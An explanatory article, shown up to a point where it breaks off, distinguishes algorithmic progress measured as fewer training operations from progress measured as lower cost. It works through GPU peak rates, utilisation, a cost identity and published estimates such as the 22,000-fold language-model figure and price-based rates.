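# Two meanings of algorithmic progress: loss per operation and cost per unit of capability

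## How operations, chip time and money make up the cost of a training run

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI models, as distinct from growth in the number or speed of their chips. Researchers and policy writers use the phrase in two senses. In the operations sense, a model reaches a given level of performance with fewer arithmetic operations. In the cost sense, it reaches that level with less money or chip time. A better model design usually counts as progress in both senses. Faster low-level software for the chips counts only in the cost sense, because the model still needs the same arithmetic. Forecasts of AI, estimates of developers' computing power and draft treaties on AI research all depend on which sense their writers meant, and the writers do not always make this clear.

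The two senses differ because of how the cost of training a model breaks down into operations, chip time and money.

### Operations and loss

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a short word or part of a word. During a training run, a computer processes a huge body of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The loss measures this error, and lower is better. Developers calculate it on text they held back from training, because a model can do well on text it has already seen by memorising it.

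Nearly all of this work consists of adding and multiplying numbers with fractional parts, which computer scientists call floating-point numbers. One addition or one multiplication is one operation, or FLOP. The training compute of a model is the total number of operations in its training run. (The near-identical abbreviation FLOPS, or FLOP/s, stands for operations per second, which is a speed.)

Developers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6 × N × D operations. Two of the six are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. For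 Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.728 × 10²⁴ operations.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to others in the same passage. Attention takes more operations as the passage gets longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, adds a term for it. With that term, a model of roughly 8 billion parameters that takes in 8,192 tokens at a time uses about 58 billion operations per token, of which attention makes up about 22%. Two counts of the same run can therefore differ by about a fifth, depending on whether they include attention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits attention from its count, but there it came to only about 2% because that model's attention stays within single documents.

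If a developer trains the same kind of model several times, with more operations each time, the loss falls along a fairly smooth line called the scaling curve. If the vertical axis shows capability instead, such as a test score, the line rises. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines better software as a shift in this curve. With a better method or better training data, the model reaches the same capability with fewer operations, or a higher capability with the same number. Researchers estimate the size of the shift in several ways, for instance by comparing models that reached the same level at different dates. Epoch AI warns that this picture is oversimplified, because a new method may tilt the curve as well as shift it, and then the saving depends on how large the run is.

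### The chip and its peak rate

Developers train large models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many operations at once. A common one is the H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the H100 has dedicated circuits for this called Tensor Cores (NVIDIA, 2022).

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second listed on its data sheet. It depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but lets the chip store, move and multiply more of them. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage for each number and doubles the peak rate. The H100 has two 8-bit formats, one with a wider range and one with finer precision. Its software can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer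 to protect the model's accuracy.

Peak rates of the H100 (the SXM version, for servers), in trillions of operations per second, from NVIDIA's data sheet:

| Number format | Figure on the data sheet | Rate for ordinary (dense) matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 67 | 67 |
| 16-bit (FP16 and BF16) | 1,979 | 989 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The 32-bit figure is the rate of the chip's ordinary circuits, outside the Tensor Cores. A footnote says that the other two figures in the middle column apply "with sparsity" and that the rate is half as high without it. Sparsity here means that many entries of a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Training runs normally use dense matrices, which have no such pattern, and the papers cited here all measure against the dense rate. Using 1,979 to calculate the chip time for an ordinary 16-bit run therefore gives half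 the true chip time.

An operation counts as one regardless of its number format. Moving a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raises the chips' peak rate, but the operation count stays the same as long as the model learns equally well.

### Utilisation, kernels and compilers

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a training run reaches, and no large run reaches all of it. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that run large models, defines utilisation as the model's observed operations per second divided by the combined peak operations per second of all the chips.

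Wani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to memory bandwidth, network latency and software overhead. According to the H100's specifications, its main memory delivers at most 3.35 terabytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, while its Tensor Cores can perform 989 trillion operations per second. To keep the Tensor Cores busy, a program has to perform about 590 operations for every number it fetches. Multiplying two large matrices can reach this ratio because each number is used in many products. When a program adds two matrices entry by entry, it uses each number in only one sum, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle most of the time.

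How close a step comes to the peak depends a good deal on its kernel, the low-level program that carries out that step on the GPU. A good kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the small, fast on-chip memory, reuses each block as often as it can, and fetches the next block while the Tensor Cores are working on the current one. A compiler translates the developer's description of a model into kernels. It can also fuse several steps into one kernel, so that the chip does not have to write an intermediate result to main memory and read it back. Better kernels and compilers do not change what the model computes, apart from small rounding differences.

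Measured utilisation varies widely. Wani and colleagues cite 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on large clusters of H100s. In the training runs for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, each H100 averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of the dense 16-bit peak. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-first models that took 9.06 × 10²¹ operations and 5,682 chip-hours to train on four H100s, which works out at about 45%. Utilisation was higher for the mid-sized models than for those with 160 million or 6 billion parameters.

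At the low end, pretraining (the main phase of training) of the Beam model reached 21% in steady operation on the newer B300 chip. Averaged over all steps, including the slow warm-up after each restart, the figure was 18%. The 18% figure is the right one for a cost calculation, since the developer pays for the warm-up too. The median fell to 13.7% in a later phase with passages of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with passages of 512,000. Some of that last drop may come from the report's operation count, which omits attention, because attention can take a larger share of the work on long passages.

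All these percentages depend on whether repeated work is counted and which peak rate is used. Some training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Beam count excludes this recomputation, so the repeated work lowers utilisation instead of adding operations. The peak can be the data-sheet rate or the highest rate measured in practice. *LLMQ* (2025) found that an NVIDIA L40S managed about 270 trillion operations per second on a single large matrix multiplication, against an advertised 362 trillion, while two consumer chips slightly exceeded their advertised peaks. *Deep Ignorance* reports its utilisation as 56% of the data-sheet rate and as 70% of the highest rate that an H100 achieves in practice on matrix multiplication, about 795 trillion operations per second.

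The choice of peak matters more in low-precision training. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak, and states that the result measures training throughput, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. A utilisation figure therefore means little without the peak rate used to calculate it. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which the chip actually delivers operations, which is the same whichever peak is used.

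### The cost identity

These quantities combine into one equation:

cost = operations needed ÷ (peak rate × utilisation) × price per chip-second

In symbols, with F for the operations, P for the peak rate, u for utilisation and p for the price of one chip for one second:

C = F ÷ (P × u) × p

Dividing the operations by the delivered rate gives chip-seconds, the number of seconds the run would take on a single chip. Multiplying by the price gives money. Take a run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s at the dense 16-bit peak, with 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

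- The delivered rate is 989 × 10¹² × 0.40, or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.
- The chip time is 10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴), or about 2.53 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, which is about 700,000 chip-hours.
- The cost is 700,000 × $2, or about $1.4 million.

A thousand H100s would finish the run in about 29 days. The result is in line with Wani and colleagues' estimate for Qwen3-8B, whose 1.728 × 10²⁴ operations come to about 1.26 million H100-hours at 38% utilisation and a peak rounded up to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

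The operations sense of algorithmic progress concerns F, the first term. The cost sense concerns the whole product C, or chip time if the price is left out. OpenAI made the same distinction when it defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. It noted that training cost in dollars is a related measure but less narrowly focused on algorithms, because it also depends on hardware, hardware utilisation and cloud infrastructure. Hardware corresponds to P and utilisation to u, while cloud infrastructure can affect both u and p.

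Of the four terms, the price has the least to do with algorithms, and it has changed a lot. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) put one-year rental contracts for an H100 at $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. For mid-October 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave $2.74 on an index of transactions and a preliminary median of $3.53 among advertised rates. On-demand rental, without a long contract, can cost more. The cloud provider Nebius raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The $2 in the example is therefore below the current market. The same 10²⁴ operations at the same utilisation would cost about $1.2 million at the lowest of these prices and $3.2 million at the highest. Measuring only software progress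 in the cost sense requires holding the chip model and the rental price constant, which gives the fixed-hardware version.

The identity covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data purchases, and earlier experiments and failed runs. OpenAI's efficiency analysis also covers only the final run, and OpenAI pointed out that this misses part of the benefit of some improvements, such as a method that trains stably under many settings and so saves the developer a long search for the right ones.

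If a new training method reaches the same loss as in the example with half the operations, 5 × 10²³, at the same utilisation, the run takes about 350,000 chip-hours and costs $0.7 million. This gain is progress in both senses. If instead an engineer writes better kernels and utilisation rises from 40% to 50%, the run takes about 560,000 chip-hours and costs $1.1 million. That saves a fifth of the money, but F, the number of operations the run needs, is still 10²⁴.

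## Progress measured as fewer operations for the same loss

In the operations sense, algorithmic progress is a ratio. Take an older and a newer training method, choose a loss, and count the operations each method needs to reach it. If the older method needs 10²⁴ operations and the newer one needs 5 × 10²³, the gain at that loss is 2. With F(L) for the operations a method needs to reach loss L:

gain at L = F_old(L) ÷ F_new(L)

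*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the same ratio as a function of the size of the run. If the older method uses C operations, the newer one reaches the same loss with C ÷ f(C) operations, where f(C) is the gain at that size. A method here means the whole recipe, including the model's design, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) and how the developer divides the budget between a bigger model and more data.

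The gain can depend on C because scaling curves can have different slopes. Over a wide range, the loss roughly follows a power law, L = E + a × C^(−α), where E is the error that remains however large the run is, and α sets how steeply the loss falls towards E. If both methods have the same α, the gain is the same for a small run and a large one. If the newer method has a larger exponent α′, the gain is scale-dependent and grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). With exponents of 0.09 and 0.12, for instance, that power is one quarter, so a run 10,000 times as large has ten times the gain.

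Nobody has trained a 2012 design with a present-day compute budget, so no complete curve of loss against operations exists for an old method. Researchers either retrain old and new models at modest sizes or fit a curve to results others have published.

### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

In OpenAI's 2020 analysis, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured progress by retraining models. They started from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their AlexNet put the correct label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs from open-source code and recorded when each one matched that score. They calculated the operation count by multiplying operations per image by images per epoch (one pass through the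 data) and by the number of epochs.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which corresponds to the required operations halving every 16 months. It used 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used about 2.6 times as many operations per epoch as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer epochs, so it used 4.3 times fewer operations overall.

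These numbers depend on the training set-up. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer models' learning-rate schedules, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown also considered measuring progress in dollars, which they agreed are what institutions eventually care about. They cited DawnBench, a public contest in cheap and fast training, where the cost of reaching 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years. Since dollar cost also reflects the hardware and how well developers use it, they counted operations instead.

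They did not keep the two senses entirely separate, though. They list gains from lower-precision arithmetic, higher GPU utilisation and better GPU kernels among the reasons why 44 might understate progress in algorithmic efficiency. These gains don't change the number of operations, so by their own definition, leaving them out does not make 44 an underestimate.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results instead of retraining networks. They estimated that the operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

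### Language models and the 22,000-fold figure

The best-known estimate for language models adapts this statistical method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published losses on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They began with a formula that relates the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

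L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. To represent algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let both terms shrink by a constant percentage each year. A newer model then behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. The fit gives one halving time for the parameters needed and another for the tokens needed. Since a run takes about 6 × N × D operations, the two rates of decline add. If the parameters and the tokens needed each halve every 16 months, the operations halve every 8 months.

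"Algorithmic progress in language models" gives a headline estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Its preferred model gave 6.1 months, and the median across all the model variants it tested was 7.5 months. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

The figure of 22,000 comes from extending this trend over nine years. One halving every 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings, and 2 to the power 14.4 is about 22,000. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also warned that some innovations might bring little or no benefit in small runs.

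Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on methods that the dataset does not record. This biases the regression's estimate of how much compute lowers the loss, and therefore its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, the original paper's first author, accepted the point in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. He called the objection potentially devastating and wrote that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

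The other problem is data quality, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues listed as a limitation of their own work. A model trained on cleaner text may reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and the fit cannot separate this effect from that of a better algorithm. In his 2026 review, Ho suggests that better data might account for most of the measured progress, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. He is not fully convinced that the numbers support this, though, and concludes that better data and scale-dependent gains are both important. Cleaner data still counts as a gain under the definition at the start of this section, because it reduces the number of operations needed.

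The older numbers are still cited despite these objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines efficiency as needing less compute for the same performance and cites a 2024 study for the rate of improvement.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions could together account for the factor of 22,000. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed one modern component at a time. They then measured how many more operations the model needed to reach a fixed loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2.

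At a loss of 5.3, the full modern transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations than an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains of the separate components gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Published estimates add a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together with the 7.9, these multiply to about 76, and the 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

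A second set of experiments suggests that most of the rest comes from the transformer having a steeper curve than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. At a loss of 4.4, the gap between the two designs had grown from 7.9 to 29. A transformer without the components researchers added after 2017 had nearly the same slope as the modern one, so the steeper curve comes from the transformer itself.

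They identified one other gain that depends on scale, which comes from how a compute budget is divided between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The older advice becomes less efficient as training runs grow.

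Extending the measured slopes to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

- 352 from the switch to transformers
- 3.7 from the better division between parameters and tokens
- 2.6 from all the gains that do not depend on scale

The product is about 3,360, or roughly a 2.1-fold gain per year, compared with 2.83-fold per year for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The total gains still differ by a factor of 6.5.

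That total is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gave the total as 6,930, about twice the figure in the later revision. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way and report that the two scale-dependent changes kept their majority share. They acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their finding that the gain grew from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments does not rely on the extrapolation.

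If most of the gain depends on scale, a small developer has seen much less algorithmic progress than a large one. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The measured rate also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget and the same method. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's loss falls faster as the number of operations increases. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. An estimate that uses a very old baseline can therefore show fast progress in a year with no new methods.

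Measurements at several sizes would settle much of this, but hardly any exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI research might speed itself up, has to assume that gains don't depend on scale, and identifies estimates at multiple scales as the ideal data.

### Estimates based on benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to that, but models soon score near 100% on each one and it stops being informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then fitted a straight line:

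capability = k × ln(F) + b

Capability is modelled as k ln(F) + b, where F is the number of training operations and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln(F), and b measures the quality of the method. The slope was estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this rise by k gives the yearly fall in ln(F) at constant capability, so the number of operations needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

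Uncertainty in k makes the estimated yearly gain uncertain. The gain is a factor of 4 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 20 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope, and the full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that k stays the same over time, which rules out scale-dependent gains.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a steeper estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper looks at models that reached a given capability level with fewer operations than any model before them, and estimates that the operations needed fall by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. This rate describes how quickly a developer can catch up with a capability that already exists, and it is determined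 by efficient models that reach the capability later.

Converted to the same unit, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Performance measure | Yearly gain in operations | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | loss on standard texts | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
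| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmark scale | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | benchmark index, most efficient models | | 16 to 60 |

Ho's 2026 review found published estimates of pretraining progress ranging from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His own best guess was a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but this includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The newer figures are higher mainly because they measure something broader than loss on a fixed text, so they don't show that the older studies miscounted.

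### What "the same performance" leaves open

The estimates in the table differ partly because "same performance" depends on choices such as which measure to use. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, an informal essay, gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Loss on test text has fallen fairly steadily over the years, while context lengths rose slowly until about 2022 and then dramatically, so the two measures would give very different histories of the field. Benchmarks can also bias the estimates, since developers can train models to do well on particular tests. Ho thinks this exaggerates measured progress, though not by much.

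After choosing a performance measure, the researcher still has to choose a threshold. An old method may need only a little more compute to reach an easy threshold, so the newer method looks only slightly better. If the threshold is too hard for the old method to reach with a realistic budget, the ratio becomes enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could have varied by around a factor of ten depending on the threshold. Hernandez and Brown had checked a second threshold and found almost the same rate, with the compute needed halving every 17 months instead of 16, but two thresholds are limited evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

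The measured gain can also depend on whether we compare the methods at the loss the older one reached or at the loss the newer one reaches. Suppose the gain is 10 for an older run of 10²⁰ operations and grows with the fourth root of the number of operations the older method uses. The newer method then matches that run with 10¹⁹ operations. If the newer method instead uses the full 10²⁰, the older method would need about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations to match it, a gain of about 22. People often quote one of these figures as if it were the other, but they agree only if the gain does not depend on scale.

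Progress can also be measured as the rise in capability when the number of operations is held fixed, instead of as a saving in operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year on their scale at constant training compute, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 points apart. Readers need the saving to find the cheapest way to reproduce a known capability, and the rise to judge what the largest developers can build next.

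### Counting the operations

All these ratios depend on a count of operations. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to get one in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The direct way is to calculate the operations for one training example from the model's design, then multiply by the number of examples processed. For a language model, this gives the standard formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token.

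A count of this kind leaves out the chip, the running time and the number format, so a faster kernel cannot change it. It therefore measures progress only in the operations sense, and sometimes misses improvements its users meant to include. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues named FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements behind progress in language models. FlashAttention computes the same attention result with less traffic between the chip's slow and fast memory. Because they approximated compute as 6 × N × D, FlashAttention could affect their estimate only indirectly, for instance by letting a developer train on longer passages and so reach a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues state that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing operation counts.

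The indirect way starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chip time × peak rate × utilisation

When a developer discloses the chips and the training time but not the number of parameters or tokens, analysts can estimate the number of operations from the hardware. For its image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips but not the number format or utilisation. Epoch AI therefore assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation. This gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

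This is where kernel gains can leak into the operations sense. Take the run of 10²⁴ operations from the previous section. At 40% utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak, it takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A year later the developer trains an identical model with better kernels, which raise utilisation to 60%. The run now takes about 468,000 chip-hours. An analyst who sees only the chip-hours and still assumes 40% calculates

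468,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 6.7 × 10²³ operations

The loss is the same and the estimated operation count is a third lower, so the analyst reports a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the true count is still 10²⁴ operations. Only chip time fell, which is progress in the cost sense. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate, this gain would look like nearly five months of algorithmic progress.

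The same thing happens with number formats. Suppose the developer keeps 40% utilisation but moves the run to 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100's dense peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the model learns equally well. The run takes about 351,000 chip-hours. An analyst who assumes the 16-bit peak arrives at 5 × 10²³ operations and reports a twofold gain that never occurred. In practice the run may speed up by less than a factor of two, because memory limits the chip or some layers stay in 16-bit, and the false gain shrinks to match the real speed-up. For both kinds of error the rule is

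false gain = delivered rate ÷ rate the analyst assumed

If a run uses both better kernels and 8-bit arithmetic, the false gain is a factor of 1.5 × 2 = 3, about a year's progress at the 2024 rate.

An analyst can also overestimate the number of operations. Assuming 40% utilisation for the Beam model, which averaged 18%, would more than double the estimate and make the model's method look correspondingly worse. If the estimates are off by the same factor for every model, the errors cancel when the analyst divides one count by another. A false trend appears only when the error changes over time, for example if utilisation rises or developers move to formats with fewer bits while the analyst's assumptions stay the same.

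Utilisation could have drifted only modestly. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%, and where a developer reports nothing, it estimates the figure from comparable models of the same period. This accounts for improvements shared across the industry but misses an advantage held by one laboratory. In a separate analysis of trends in training compute, Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation has been rising, but left the trend out because the data were poor and the effect was small. Even an industry-wide rise from 30% to 50% would create a false gain of only a factor of 1.7 in total. That matters little next to a gain of thousands of times over a decade, but it could be most of the measured gain between two models released a few months apart.

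Faster software can distort an operation count estimated from hardware use, but not one calculated from a model's design. Hernandez and Brown counted operations per image with a software tool, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used parameters and tokens, so neither estimate has this problem. Erdil and Besiroglu also worked from model designs. They excluded re-implementations of older models, partly because newer chip libraries might make those models look better, though a faster library alone could not have changed their counts. MIRI's estimate takes its training compute from Epoch AI, whose figures come from both methods. Epoch AI notes that counting operations is often useful for older research, where hardware details may be missing. Developers disclose the least about the recent commercial models that drive the highest estimates, so operation counts for those models are more likely to rest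 on an assumed utilisation and an assumed number format.

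## Progress measured as lower cost for the same capability

In the cost sense, algorithmic progress is also a ratio, with the bill in place of the operation count. If a test score cost $10 million to reach with last year's methods and costs $2 million with this year's, the gain is 5. The cost identity splits that gain into factors:

C_old ÷ C_new = (F_old ÷ F_new) × (u_new ÷ u_old) × (R_new ÷ R_old)

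F is operations and u is utilisation, as before. R is price-performance, the peak operations that a dollar buys (P ÷ p). The first factor alone is the gain in the operations sense. The cost sense also includes the other two, and people who measure cost differ on how much of those two to count.

### Raw cost, hardware-adjusted cost and fixed hardware

Raw cost includes everything that affects the price of a run, so a cheaper chip, a fall in rental prices and a seller accepting a thinner profit margin all count as progress. Prices can also rise. In SemiAnalysis's figures, H100 rental went from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months. Suppose a developer repeated the run of 10²⁴ operations at the later price, with better kernels that raised utilisation from 40% to 50%. Chip time would fall by a fifth, but raw cost would rise by about a tenth, from about $1.19 million to $1.32 million.

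To calculate hardware-adjusted cost, analysts divide the raw gain by the improvement in price-performance over the same period. This removes R and leaves the gains from fewer operations and higher utilisation, including those from better kernels. Savings from a change of number format are harder to classify, because R depends on a peak rate that varies with the format. If a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the saving looks like a software gain when the analyst's price-performance index follows 16-bit peaks, but counts as a hardware gain if the index switches to 8-bit peaks at the same time.

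The fixed-hardware version compares chip time on one kind of chip. Gains from better kernels count, and so do gains from low-precision formats if the chip has circuits for them. The size of the cluster must also stay constant, as an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, shows. A developer with 60% utilisation buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating, and gets back to 60% through clever programming. This is a gain of 1.5 times over the old software on the larger cluster, but utilisation is the same as it was a year earlier.

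| Change | Raw cost | Hardware-adjusted cost | Fixed-hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations for the same result | counts | counts | counts |
| Better kernels | counts | counts | counts |
| Number format with fewer bits | counts | depends on the peak rate in the index | counts if the chip supports it |
| Chip with more peak operations per dollar | counts | drops out | drops out |
| Lower rental price for the same chip | counts | drops out if the index follows rental prices | drops out |
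| Thinner margin for the seller of a finished service | counts | counts | drops out |

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, belongs in the top row. The small model needs fewer operations to reach a score that used to require a bigger model. The comparison usually excludes the cost of training the larger model.

The same essay offers a rough training example, although its writer claims no experience of training language models. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. Raw cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, optimisations for particular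 hardware 2.5, and better data 8. On that guess, the gain is 100-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and 40-fold when measured in operations. The dollar totals are much more certain than the split. The 5,376 TPU-hours and 24 H100-hours can't be compared directly because the chips are different.

### How "The Price of Progress" arrives at 3× a year

Most cost estimates for language models are of the price of running a model, because sellers publish those prices and rarely disclose training costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from these prices. It defines algorithmic progress in running models as a reduction in the operations needed for a given task, which is the operations sense of the term. But its data contain no operation counts, so its estimates rely on prices.

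They start with the cost of running a benchmark. For each model, they multiply the tokens it read and wrote during the test by the lowest token prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, which tracks AI models and their prices. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software repair). Counting every token matters because reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so such a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question.

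To compare models of unequal ability, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a constant score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. Within it, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is compatible with no progress.

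These figures still include changes in profit margins. To reduce that effect, a second fit used only open-weight models. Their parameters are public, so any company with GPUs can sell access, and competition should push prices towards the cost of the hardware. The yearly factors were 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Almost no open-weight models had SWE-bench results.

They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an Epoch AI estimate of how fast GPUs improve, and got 3.2 and 3.3, hence the "around 3× per year" in their abstract. They did this by multiplying by 0.7, as if the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year. But the title of the Epoch AI source gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, so they should have divided by 1.3, which gives about 3.5 and 3.6. The error is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the GPQA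 Diamond figure is 1.5 to 6.8.

What does the 3× consist of? The price of one answer is roughly

tokens × operations per token ÷ (u × R) × the seller's mark-up

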